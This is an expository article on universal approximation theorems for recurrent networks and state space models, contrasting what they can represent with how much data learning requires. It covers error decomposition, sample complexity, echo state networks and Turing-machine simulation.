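# Universal Approximation in Recurrent Networks and State Space Models, and What It Leaves Open About Learning from Data

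## Representing a function and learning it from data

Universal approximation theorems are mathematical results about what neural networks can represent. The earliest, from the late 1980s, concern feedforward networks, which pass an input of fixed size once through a stack of layers. Others concern recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and state space models (SSMs), which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running state. In each case, the result is roughly that for almost any well-behaved function, some large enough network of the given kind approximates it as closely as one likes.

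In practice, people train a network on a finite number of examples and hope to arrive at good weights, because they don't get those weights from a universal approximation theorem. How many examples this takes is a separate mathematical question, and the answer can differ enormously between universal models. Eight bodies of work bear on what these models can represent and how much data they need to learn it: recurrent networks as approximators of dynamical systems, recurrent networks as Turing machines, linear recurrences with long memory, deep state space models as universal approximators, a proved learning rate for regression, looking up a token in a long sequence, tracking a changing state, and the measured data efficiency of language models.

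### Functions of a sequence

A sequence function takes inputs x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on, and returns an output y_t at each step t that may depend on every input up to that step. Examples include a running average of a temperature record and the function that turns the beginning of a sentence into probabilities for the next word. In *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that approximating sequence functions differs from ordinary function approximation in the size of the input. A sequence may have no last element, in which case the input space has infinitely many dimensions.

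An RNN copes with any length by keeping a state vector h_t with a fixed number of coordinates m, the width of the network. At each step it computes

h_t = σ(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)

and reads the output off the state as a weighted sum of its coordinates. W and U are matrices of weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, usually the hyperbolic tangent, that acts on each coordinate separately. The same W and U serve at every step, so the number of weights does not grow with the length of the sequence. A network of width 100 that reads one number per step has 10,000 weights in W, 100 in U and 100 in the output, whether the sequence has ten elements or ten million.

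A linear SSM drops the nonlinearity from the update:

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t,  y_t = C h_t.

If the state starts at zero, repeatedly substituting the update into itself gives y_t as the sum of C A^k B x_{t-k} over all lags k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The output is a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights that depend only on how long ago each input arrived. Engineers call this operation a linear filter and the list of weights its kernel. When A is diagonal, with entries a_1 to a_S, the kernel at lag k is the sum of the terms b_s a_s^k. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) writes the kernel this way, as a sum of S exponentials, one for each coordinate of the state. A single layer computes only linear functions of its input, so practical models stack several layers with nonlinear functions between them.

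In a selective SSM, the matrices depend on the current input, h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1} + B(x_t) x_t, so one input can leave the state almost unchanged while another can overwrite it. Mamba, a language-model architecture, is a selective SSM. A transformer keeps no fixed-size running state because each position can attend directly to all earlier positions.

### What a universal approximation theorem guarantees

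For every target function H in a stated class and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a width m and weights for a network of that width such that the network's output stays within ε of H. The order of the quantifiers matters because the width and weights can depend on both H and ε.

The width is chosen after the target and the tolerance, and may depend on both. A more intricate target or a tighter tolerance may need a wider network. Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020), in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, note that for the common nonlinearities and many classes of functions, no single width works for all targets and tolerances. The approximation statement also depends on the class of targets and how distance is measured. Jiang and colleagues add that sequences without a beginning or end generally require stricter conditions than sequences of bounded length.

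The statement of the universal approximation theorem includes neither the number of training examples nor a training procedure, and often the proof does not produce the weights. One classical argument, due to Cybenko and retold by Gühring and colleagues, is by contradiction. Suppose the networks could not get arbitrarily close to some continuous function. Then, by a theorem of functional analysis, there is a nonzero measure (a way of assigning positive and negative values to regions of the input space) against which every possible neuron integrates to zero. No such measure exists for S-shaped nonlinearities, so the supposition is false. This proves that a good network exists without giving its weights or number of neurons.

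An approximation rate is more informative. It bounds the best error that networks of size m can achieve, and so shows how fast that error falls as m grows. Jiang and colleagues use as their model case Jackson's theorem on approximating a periodic function by sums of m sines and cosines. If the function has α continuous derivatives, the error is at most a constant times m^(-α). Doubling the number of terms therefore halves the bound for a function with one derivative and quarters it for a function with two. Two families can both be universal yet suit quite different targets, and only the rates show this difference.

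*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that, within its setting, a family of feedforward networks is universal exactly when it contains some nonlinearity that is not a linear function plus a constant, which is a very weak condition. The paper's explicit bounds on depth, width and size come instead from the best elementary algorithm for computing the target, which its construction translates step by step into a network.

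Even the most precise approximation rate describes model size, not the number of training examples. Textbook-style treatments have started to state such limits explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that "A universal approximation theorem is not a training theorem", and that it is not a generalisation theorem either. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives the same warning about efficiency, training and generalisation.

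### Three sources of error

A universal approximation theorem concerns one part of a trained model's error. Examples come from an unknown probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs. The risk R(f) of a function f is its average loss on new examples from that distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the n training examples. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the weights with the lowest empirical risk, sometimes with a limit or penalty on their size. Fitting a straight line to points by least squares is an example.

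Four functions now matter. Call f* the best function of all, f_H the best function in the model family, f_S the family member with the lowest error on the training set, and f̂ whatever the training run returns. Then

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R(f_S)] + [R(f_S) − R(f_H)] + [R(f_H) − R(f*)].

The three brackets are the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error. Gühring and colleagues use the same split but call the optimisation error "training error". Optimisation error arises because training a network is a non-convex problem that gradient descent solves only approximately. Estimation error arises because a finite sample represents the distribution imperfectly. A universal approximation theorem covers only the approximation error, and guarantees that enlarging the family can make it as small as one likes.

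Enlarging the family can reduce approximation error but make the learned function's predictions worse, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call the bias-complexity tradeoff in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Suppose ten noisy points lie near a line. Polynomials of degree at most nine include every straight line, so their approximation error is no larger than that of the lines. But a degree-nine polynomial can pass through all ten points exactly, and its predictions between them will usually be much worse than a fitted line's because it fits the noise.

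Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learning method needs to reach a given error. The textbook's simplest case is a cut-off on the number line, where points on one side are labeled 1 and points on the other are labeled 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, any cut-off that labels log(2/δ)/ε examples correctly has error at most ε, so 369 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

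That family contains infinitely many cut-offs, yet 369 examples suffice, so the amount of data needed must depend on something other than the number of members. Learning theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that members of the family can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off of this kind can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. It is 2 for intervals and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. A family with yes/no outputs is learnable from a finite number of examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For a family of VC dimension d, the required number grows like d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, if some member makes no errors, and like d/ε² if none does. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but thresholding sin(θx) gives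 a family with one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

For models with real-valued outputs, covering numbers serve a similar purpose. The covering number of a family at scale ε is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the family to lie within ε of one of them. For example, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all constants between 0 and 1 at scale 0.1. Both measures describe a family's capacity, which is the variety of behaviours it can show on a finite sample.

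A minimax rate describes how hard a class of targets is to learn, whichever method is used. A method's worst-case error is its largest error on any target in the class, and the minimax rate is how fast the best method's worst-case error falls as the number of examples n grows. For linear functions of d inputs, observed with noise of variance σ², the rate is σ²d/n, and ordinary least squares attains it.

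### A learner that rules nothing out

There are 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20. Suppose each has a label, 0 or 1, and a learner that rules out no labelling in advance sees the labels of 10,000 strings and has to guess the rest. For any string outside the training set, the labellings that agree with the training data come in pairs that differ only on that string, so any guess is correct for exactly half of them. Even after a million examples, the learner's guesses on the remaining 48,576 strings are right half the time, averaged over all labellings.

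Wolpert proved a theorem of this kind in 1996, and such results are known as "no free lunch" theorems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same pairing to prove a sharper version. If a learner receives fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a labelling on which, with probability at least 1/7, its error is at least 1/8, although another learner would get that labelling entirely right. For the strings of length 20, this covers every training set of up to 524,287 examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the Bayesian counterpart, in which a statistician who starts with equal belief in every possible function never changes their beliefs about the unseen inputs, however much data arrives.

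The argument carries over to universal families of unlimited size. For any finite set of distinct points on the real line and any assignment of +1 and −1 to them, some continuous function takes exactly those values. A universal family contains a network that stays within 1/2 of that function at each of these points, so the sign of the network's output reproduces the assignment. The family can therefore label any finite set in every possible way, which means that its VC dimension is infinite and no finite number of examples is enough to learn under every distribution.

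That conclusion concerns the family with no cap on its width. If the width is capped and the nonlinearities are the usual ones, the VC dimension is finite and a bound exists, but the family is no longer universal. A learner can also let the width grow slowly as data accumulate and eventually get arbitrarily close to the target, but how much data that takes depends on the target.

The other qualification is that real-world labellings are not drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible. Fewer than two in a million have a program at least twenty bits shorter than the string itself. But by using trained networks as compressors, the team encoded the labels of several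 tabular datasets, and of the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in far fewer bits than a plain listing takes. They also found that models tend to favour simple data. The language model GPT-3 produced simple number sequences with exponentially higher probability than complicated ones, and even language models with random, untrained weights showed this bias. Convolutional networks designed for images did well on tabular data with no spatial structure.

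An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some solutions among all those that fit the data. The experiments are good evidence that a shared bias towards simplicity is part of why learning with very flexible models works at all. They do not show how many examples any particular model needs to learn a particular target.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The network's neurons are rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. The first d weights project the points onto a line so that no two coincide. Another n set the thresholds, one just below each point on the line. The last n are the output weights, chosen from left to right. Each neuron affects only its own point and those further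 right, so its output weight can be chosen to fit that point without changing the fit at earlier ones.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights. One of the networks the team trained, a small version of the Inception architecture, had 1,649,402. Without data augmentation or weight decay, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. The team then replaced the training labels with random ones, keeping the architecture, its size and the optimiser the same. The network again reached 100% on the training images, but 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level for ten classes. A capacity measure that does not depend on the labels has the same value for both runs, so it cannot by itself explain why only the first network generalised.

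### One filter, two targets

A small example quantifies the difference between representing a function and learning it. Each training example consists of a fresh sequence of 1,000 independent inputs, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single output, which is a weighted sum of those inputs plus noise of variance 1. The input at lag k has weight 0.99^k, so the most recent input has weight 1, the input 100 steps back has weight about 0.37, and the oldest has weight close to 0. The noise adds 1 to every predictor's expected squared error, and the excess error is the amount above that. A predictor that always outputs zero has an excess error of about 50, and the goal is to reduce it to 0.01.

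One way to learn the filter is to fit all 1,000 weights by least squares. This free kernel can represent any linear filter over 1,000 steps. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that, for Gaussian inputs, the expected excess error of least squares with d unknowns is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1). With d = 1,000 and σ² = 1, it reaches 0.01 at n = 101,001. The paper also proves that least squares is exactly minimax here, so no other method has a lower worst-case error over all possible sets of 1,000 weights. Changing the input distribution would not lower this worst-case error much, since it is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every distribution.

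The other way is to fit the recurrence h_t = a h_{t-1} + b x_t and output the final state. Its kernel at lag k is b a^k, and the target is the case a = 0.99, b = 1, so there are two unknowns. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) restates the classical result that a correctly specified model with d parameters, fitted to n examples, has an excess risk of about d/(2n) in log-loss. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, the log-loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so the excess squared error is about d/n. With d = 2, an excess squared error of 0.01 takes about 200 examples.

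The figure of 200 is less reliable than the figure of 101,001 because it keeps only the leading term for large n and assumes that training finds the best a and b, which is a non-convex problem. Still, the recurrence needs roughly one five-hundredth of the data.

In *How Many Samples are Needed*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved a general error bound for linear recurrences with r state coordinates that read d numbers at each of L steps. With n samples, the squared error of least squares is at most of order (d + L)·min(r, d)/n, up to logarithms, compared with Ld/n for a model that gives every input its own weight. With 10,000 numbers per step, 1,000 steps and 10 state coordinates, the numerators are 110,000 and 10 million. The bound shows no saving when each step brings a single number, as in the filter example, because the numerators are then 1,001 and 1,000. The classical estimate is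 the better guide in that case.

Suppose the output is instead the input from 700 steps back, plus the same noise. The two-parameter recurrence cannot represent this target, because its kernel is a smooth exponential curve and the target's kernel is a single spike. Setting a = 1 and b = 1/1,000 averages all the inputs and lowers the excess error only from 1 to 0.999, and the best choice of a and b does hardly better. Even a billion examples would not reduce this error, because all of it is approximation error. The free kernel represents the target exactly but still needs 101,001 examples. Mourtada's formula for least squares does not depend on the true weights, so a simple target does not reduce the number of examples needed.

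The echo can be learned from few examples by a model that outputs one past input and has only the lag to learn, a number from 0 to 999. The chance that a given wrong lag fits n examples at least as well as the true one is at most (2/3)^(n/2). There are 999 wrong lags, and choosing any of them gives an excess error of 2, so the expected excess error falls below 0.01 by 61 examples. On the decaying filter, the best this model can do is output the latest input, and its excess error stays near 49.

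| Model | Unknowns | Examples needed, decaying filter | Examples needed, echo at lag 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free kernel | 1,000 weights | about 101,000 | about 101,000 |
| Two-parameter recurrence | a and b | about 200 | no number suffices |
| Single lag | one lag out of 1,000 | no number suffices | at most 61 |

Both targets can be described in one line, so Kolmogorov complexity does not separate them. They differ in how their descriptions fit the model. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* analyses this same copying task for linear recurrences of any fixed size and finds that error rises with the lag. The task is hard when inputs are independent, but when neighbouring inputs are similar, a kernel that only roughly matches the lag recovers much of the answer.

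What a model learns from data also depends on the training method. Sun, Oymak and Fazel (2022), in *System Identification via Nuclear Norm Regularization*, keep the kernel free but add a penalty that favours kernels a small recurrence could produce. With suitably designed inputs, the number of observations their method needs depends on the size of that recurrence. In their experiments, plain least squares did poorly on the kind of target used here, a small system whose response fades slowly. Both methods choose from the same set of functions, so a theorem about what that set contains would not distinguish them.

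The amount of data needed depends on both the model and the target, so a statement such as "this architecture needs little data" is incomplete without a specified target.

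## Recurrent networks as approximators of dynamical systems

Many sequences come from systems that follow a fixed rule. The temperature of a room in an hour's time depends on its temperature now and on the heating in between. Engineers write such a system as

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x_t),  y_t = h(s_t),

where s_t is the state, x_t the input and y_t the output that an observer can measure. An RNN has the same form, except that one particular formula replaces g and a weighted sum replaces h. The classical approximation theorems for RNNs prove that nothing much is lost by this restriction, at least over a limited stretch of time.

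### Two theorems for a finite stretch of time

The discrete-time theorem is due to Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*. Their network is

z_{t+1} = σ(A z_t + B x_t + c),  ŷ_t = C z_t,

with z_t for the network's state, since h now stands for the target's output function. The nonlinearity σ can be any continuous S-shaped function. For every tolerance and every finite number of steps T, some network of this form has outputs within the tolerance of the target's at each step from 1 to T. The proof assumes that one compact set, meaning a closed region of limited size, contains every state and input that occurs in those T steps.

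That assumption excludes some common models of noise. A Gaussian input can exceed any limit, so no compact set is certain to contain it. *Learning Stochastic Dynamics with Statistics-Informed Neural Network* (2022) extends the theorem to Gaussian inputs, but the extended version holds only in probability.

The theorem is stated for any measurable g, including functions with jumps, but its proof does not support this. The proof requires a feedforward network that is close to g at every point of the compact set, and the feedforward theorem it relies on provides one only when g is continuous. For other measurable functions, that theorem allows large errors on a set of small probability. Suppose g jumps from −1 to 1 when the state crosses zero. A continuous network must pass through the values in between, so its error near zero is at least 1, however wide the network is. The safe reading is that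 the theorem covers only continuous g and h.

Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, treat continuous time, and published their theorem in a journal in 1993. Their target is a differential equation s′(t) = F(s(t)) with n state coordinates and no inputs, where F has continuous derivatives. Their network obeys

u′(t) = −u(t)/τ + Wσ(u(t)),

where τ is a time constant that sets how fast each unit decays when it receives no signal. For every compact set of starting points, every finite time T and every ε > 0, there is a network with n output units and some number of hidden units that tracks every trajectory from that set. If the network starts in a suitable state, its output units stay within ε of the trajectory at all times from 0 to T. As a corollary, such networks can trace any continuous curve over a finite time.

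### From a feedforward network to a recurrent one

Both proofs reduce the problem to the approximation theorem for feedforward networks. In discrete time, the argument starts from a feedforward network with one hidden layer that approximates g on the compact set:

g(s, x) ≈ P σ(Q s + B x + c).

Applying this approximation repeatedly gives an approximate state ŝ_t, with ŝ_{t+1} = P σ(Q ŝ_t + B x_t + c). This is not yet an RNN of the required form, because the matrix P sits outside the nonlinearity. The remedy is to keep track of the hidden layer instead of the state. Let z_{t+1} = σ(Q ŝ_t + B x_t + c). Then ŝ_t = P z_t, and substituting this gives

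z_{t+1} = σ(QP z_t + B x_t + c),

which is an RNN with recurrent matrix A = QP. Its width is the number of hidden neurons that the feedforward network needed, which may be far larger than the number of coordinates in the original state.

The output needs one more step, because h may be nonlinear and the network can only take a weighted sum of its state. Since ŝ_t depends on z_{t-1} and x_{t-1}, a second feedforward network can approximate h(ŝ_t) from those two quantities. Schäfer and Zimmermann add this network's hidden neurons to the state. The extra neurons receive signals from the original ones but send none back, so they don't change the simulated dynamics. The output is then a weighted sum of the extra neurons.

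A small case shows the construction at work. Take the leaky average s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t + 0.1 x_t, with inputs between −1 and 1 and output y_t = s_t. Because tanh(v) is close to v when v is small, one neuron is enough: 20 tanh(0.045 s + 0.005 x) differs from 0.9 s + 0.1 x by at most 0.00084. Here P = 20 and Q = 0.045, so A = 0.9, and the RNN is

z_{t+1} = tanh(0.9 z_t + 0.005 x_t),  ŷ_t = 20 z_t.

Funahashi and Nakamura use a similar change of variables in continuous time. Their hidden units represent z = Bs + θ, the input to the feedforward network's hidden layer, and evolve alongside output units that represent s. The change of variables produces extra terms that are not in the network's equation, but a large enough τ makes them negligible. Schäfer and Zimmermann assume that the approximate trajectory stays where the approximation is good. Funahashi and Nakamura ensure this by approximating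 F on a slightly enlarged copy of the compact set and making the error smaller than the added margin.

### How errors grow

A network that is nearly right at each step may be far off after many steps, because each step starts from the previous step's slightly wrong state. Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, distinguishes map approximation, which concerns the error of a single step, from trajectory approximation, which concerns the error after many steps. Map approximation is essentially the problem that feedforward theory already addresses.

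Let ε be the largest error of a single step, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of g in the state, which means that g maps two states a distance d apart to states at most Ld apart. If e_t is the error in the state at step t, then

e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + ε.

The first term is the old error after one more application of g, and the second is the new error. Starting from e_0 = 0, the bound after T steps is

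e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^{T−1}) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

Schäfer and Zimmermann argue only that a small enough ε exists because T is finite. The formula shows how small it has to be. For a total error of 0.01, the largest allowable error per step is:

| Lipschitz constant L | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

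With L = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10, so the one-neuron network for the leaky average stays within 0.0084 of its target at every step. With L = 1.1, keeping the same error bound for another hundred steps requires a single-step error about 14,000 times smaller.

The bound is attainable. The system s_{t+1} = 1.1 s_t stays at 0 if it starts there, while the approximation ŝ_{t+1} = 1.1 ŝ_t + ε drifts away at exactly the rate in the formula. Errors can also grow quickly when the target's state stays within a fixed range. The rule s_{t+1} = 4 s_t(1 − s_t) keeps the state between 0 and 1, but the gap between two nearby states doubles on average at each step, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to the size of the whole interval in about 33 steps.

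In continuous time, Funahashi and Nakamura use the corresponding bound, (ε/L)(e^{LT} − 1), which also grows exponentially with T when L is positive.

Tolerances this small can require very large networks. Hanson (2020), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures*, quotes a bound for a class of smooth functions studied by Andrew Barron. A feedforward network with N neurons can approximate these functions with an error of at most a constant divided by √N. If the constant is 1, a million neurons are enough for an error of 10⁻³ and about 190 trillion are enough for 7 × 10⁻⁸, though a particular target may need far fewer. The horizon T therefore affects the size of the network, and Hanson points out that it also affects the number of training samples, although in many applications T is not known in advance.

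### Stability and fading memory

Assuming that the target system damps errors removes the need for a finite time horizon. Hanson and Raginsky (2020), in *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets*, prove that continuous-time RNNs can reproduce the trajectories of suitably stable systems over infinite time. Hanson's thesis states the conditions in full. First, if two copies of the system start from different states and receive the same inputs, the gap between them must shrink towards zero at a rate that depends only on the initial gap and the time elapsed. Second, the influence of a small disturbance, summed over all later times, must be at most some finite number b.

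The result follows from that second condition. A small error at one moment has a limited total effect, so if the network's error in the rate of change is at most ε, the trajectory's error never exceeds bε. For a system whose gaps shrink like ce^{−κt}, b is c/κ. For the leaky average, in discrete time, the corresponding factor is 1/(1 − L) = 10. The decay can also be polynomial, like 1/(t+1)^{1+κ} with κ > 0.

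A system can meet such a condition even if individual steps enlarge errors. In Bishop's example, a coin toss selects one of two maps of the plane at each step. One stretches the horizontal direction by 10/9 and halves the vertical, and the other halves the horizontal and stretches the vertical by 10/9. Either map alone can enlarge the gap between two states, but over two steps the expected gap shrinks by more than a tenth, because the maps often undo each other's stretching. Bishop's theorem covers random systems of this kind with unbounded inputs over infinite time.

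Another approach drops the state and considers only how the output depends on the inputs. A system has fading memory if two input sequences that are close in the recent past give close outputs, even if they differ greatly in the distant past. Formally, for some weights w_0, w_1, w_2, … that decrease to zero, every ε must have a δ such that the two outputs at time t differ by less than ε whenever the weighted differences w_k |x_{t−k} − x′_{t−k}| are all below δ. Boyd and Chua introduced this condition in 1985 and proved that Volterra series, which are sums of weighted products of past inputs, can approximate any system that satisfies it over infinite time.

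The leaky average has fading memory. Inputs that arrived 44 or more steps ago have a combined weight of 0.9^44, or about 0.0097, so a function of the last 44 inputs comes within 0.01 of the output. A system that detects whether a 1 has ever appeared in its input does not have fading memory, because a single 1 affects the output forever.

*Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) shows that, for bounded inputs, fading memory is a form of continuity and does not restrict how fast the influence of old inputs dies out. A system that outputs the input from 700 steps back has fading memory, as does one that outputs the input from 7 million steps back. Fading memory therefore makes approximation over infinite time possible, but it does not determine how large a network is needed, which depends on the approximation rate for slow memory.

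The stability assumption also removes part of the reason for using a recurrent network. If only recent inputs matter, a feedforward network that reads a long enough window of them can approximate the same function. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, prove that feedforward networks approximate stable recurrent ones well, both for prediction and for training by gradient descent. In their experiments, stable recurrent models often performed as well as unstable ones on benchmark tasks, so those benchmarks may seldom require the indefinite memory that stability excludes.

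### Echo state networks

An echo state network is an RNN whose recurrent weights A, input weights B and offsets c are drawn at random and then kept fixed. Only the output weights C are trained, by linear regression. The recurrent part, called the reservoir, turns the input history into a large collection of signals, and the regression fits a linear combination of these signals to the target. Training is easy because least squares has an exact solution.

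Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that for every fading-memory system with bounded inputs, and every ε > 0, some echo state network stays within ε of it at all times. Their proof starts with an approximating system from their earlier work. Its update is linear in the state, with coefficients that are polynomials in the input, and shrinks the distance between states by a factor K < 1 at each step. They then approximate that update with a feedforward network, which the same change of variables as before turns into an RNN. Because K < 1, errors of at most δ per step add up to at most δ/(1 − K) in the state, however long the sequence.

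In this theorem, "echo state network" refers only to the form of the equations. The proof constructs A, B and c for a given target, with no random draw, whereas in practice people draw the reservoir at random before fitting it to a target. The order matters because regression on a fixed reservoir of N neurons can only produce weighted sums of N particular signals, and no such collection can approximate every fading-memory system. A random reservoir could still work well for the targets people care about, and experience suggests that it often does. Grigoryeva and Ortega state that their theorem does not fully explain this, and they left the question open.

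A smaller gap in the 2018 theorem is that it does not guarantee the echo state property for the approximating network. A network has this property if each infinite input history determines exactly one sequence of states. Without it, the output could depend on the network's initial state, however long ago it started. *Fading memory echo state networks are universal* (2020) closes the gap by proving that the approximating network can have both the echo state property and fading memory.

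### A bound on the number of observations

In *Risk Bounds for Reservoir Computing*, Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2019) bound the gap between training error (empirical risk) and true error (risk) for every network in a class at once, a guarantee that universality does not provide. The bound controls the estimation error, and they left the approximation error to a later paper.

Unlike in the earlier filter example, the learner sees a single sequence of n observations, such as daily share prices, in which neighbouring values depend on each other. The bound therefore needs an assumption about that dependence. Each observation must be a function of present and past independent random shocks, and the effect of old shocks must die out. More exactly, if all shocks that are τ or more steps old are replaced with fresh ones, the expected change in the present value must fall either exponentially in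 τ or like a power, τ^(−α). GARCH(1,1), a standard model of financial volatility, satisfies the exponential condition under its usual parameter restrictions. Long-memory models called ARFIMA satisfy only the power condition.

The networks must satisfy conditions too:

- The state update shrinks gaps between states by at least a common factor r < 1 and responds to changes in the input at a limited rate.
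- The states and the output weights stay below fixed limits.
- The loss grows at most in proportion to the error, which permits absolute error but not squared error.

The proof cuts the sequence into blocks. If observations more than τ steps apart are nearly independent, a sequence of length n behaves roughly like n/τ independent examples, so standard tools for independent data apply. The proof requires the state to contract so that a network's output depends very little on inputs from earlier blocks. Contraction also ensures that not knowing what came before the first observation changes the average training error by at most a constant divided by n.

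When dependence falls exponentially, the expected gap between training error and true error is at most of order √(log n / n). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap takes four times as much data. Under the power condition, the gap falls as n^(−1/(2 + 1/α)). For an ARFIMA model with memory parameter 0.3, α is 0.2 and the exponent is −1/7, so halving the gap takes 128 times as much data.

For echo state networks, the largest recurrent weight allowed for each neuron, summed over all neurons, must be below 1 when σ is the hyperbolic tangent.

 

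With 1,000 neurons and the same limit for each, every recurrent weight must be below 0.001. If the weights are random numbers of that size, each step shrinks the state to about 6% of its length or less, so an input has almost no effect on the state after a few steps. The bound depends on the number of neurons only through such limits on the weights, so a wide network with small weights needs no more data than a narrow one.

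The main term in the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − λ), so the bound requires more observations as memory gets longer. Suppose the loss is absolute error, the limits on the input and output weights are set so that their contribution to the bound is 1, and dependence in the data also fades at the rate λ. The bound then guarantees an expected gap below 0.1 after about 6 million observations for λ = 0.9 and about 9 billion for λ = 0.99. Real networks may need far fewer, since the bound has to hold for the worst network in the class.

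With these limits, the class is also no longer universal. If the input and output weights contribute a factor of at most 1, changing the input from 700 steps back changes the output by at most λ^700 times as much. For λ = 0.9, this factor is about 10⁻³², so no network in the class can reproduce the input from 700 steps back, although by Grigoryeva and Ortega's theorem some echo state network can. Raising λ to 0.999 raises λ^700 to about 0.5, but makes the factor 1/(1 − λ) a hundred times larger. No single class of echo state networks satisfies both the approximation theorem and the sample bound.

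Gonon and colleagues also bound the difference between training error and true error for reservoirs with random weights. These bounds do not show that a random reservoir will have a small training error.

### Width, weight size and training

The theorems of Schäfer and Zimmermann and of Funahashi and Nakamura give no formula for the width. Hanson gives one for stable systems whose update belongs to Barron's class. With one state coordinate, a tolerance of 0.01 and every constant in the formula equal to 1, about 160,000 neurons are enough. The leaky average, also a stable system with one state coordinate, needed only one neuron for similar accuracy. The formula gives a sufficient width, but it is a poor guide to the width a given target requires.

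The weights have no limit either. In the leaky-average network, reducing the single-step error by a factor of 100 requires using a part of the tanh curve ten times closer to zero, which raises the output weight from 20 to 200. The state then stays between −0.005 and 0.005, and the output weight multiplies any rounding error in it by 200.

The proofs suggest a way to find the weights without training a recurrent network. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) builds on Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem by fitting a feedforward network to the system's rate of change and then converting it into a recurrent one. This requires knowing the rate of change at many states, whereas a typical data set contains only inputs and outputs.

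Even when the states are available, fitting gives a weaker guarantee than the proofs require. Training makes the average error small at the states in the data, but the error bound depends on the largest error anywhere in the compact set. A trajectory that drifts into a region with few training examples can have a large error there, and if L is above 1, later steps may amplify it.

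## Recurrent networks that simulate Turing machines

The size of a recurrent network that approximates a dynamical system may depend on the target system, the error tolerance and the length of time. But Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate a Turing machine exactly, for as long as the machine runs.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a control unit with finitely many states and a tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there, changes state and moves one cell left or right. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore compute anything a computer program can.

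The network is an RNN with rational weights. Its nonlinearity σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, and sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1.

### A stack stored in one number

The proof first replaces the tape with two stacks. A stack is a list in which a machine can access only the top symbol, which it can read, remove ("pop") or cover with a new one ("push"). One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's head and the other holds the rest, so moving the head means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. Neurons that switch between 0 and 1 can represent the control unit. The stacks are harder to represent because they can grow without limit while the number of neurons stays fixed.

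Siegelmann and Sontag store a whole stack of 0s and 1s in the value of one neuron, as a fraction in base 4. The symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, the symbol 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375, and an empty stack is 0. Every stack operation is then a simple formula in the stored number q:

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0, 1 |
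|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Check that the stack is not empty | σ(4q) | 1 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 0.46484375 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 | 0.96484375 |
| Pop the top symbol a | 4q − 2a − 1 | 0.4375 |

The last result is 1/4 + 3/16, which is the code for the remaining stack 0, 1.

The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between the values of stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top. In the first case q is below 1/2, and in the second it is at least 3/4, so σ(4q − 2) always equals the top symbol exactly. In ordinary binary, a stack with 0 on top and many 1s below it would have almost the same value as a stack with a single 1, and a network with fixed weights could not always separate the two.

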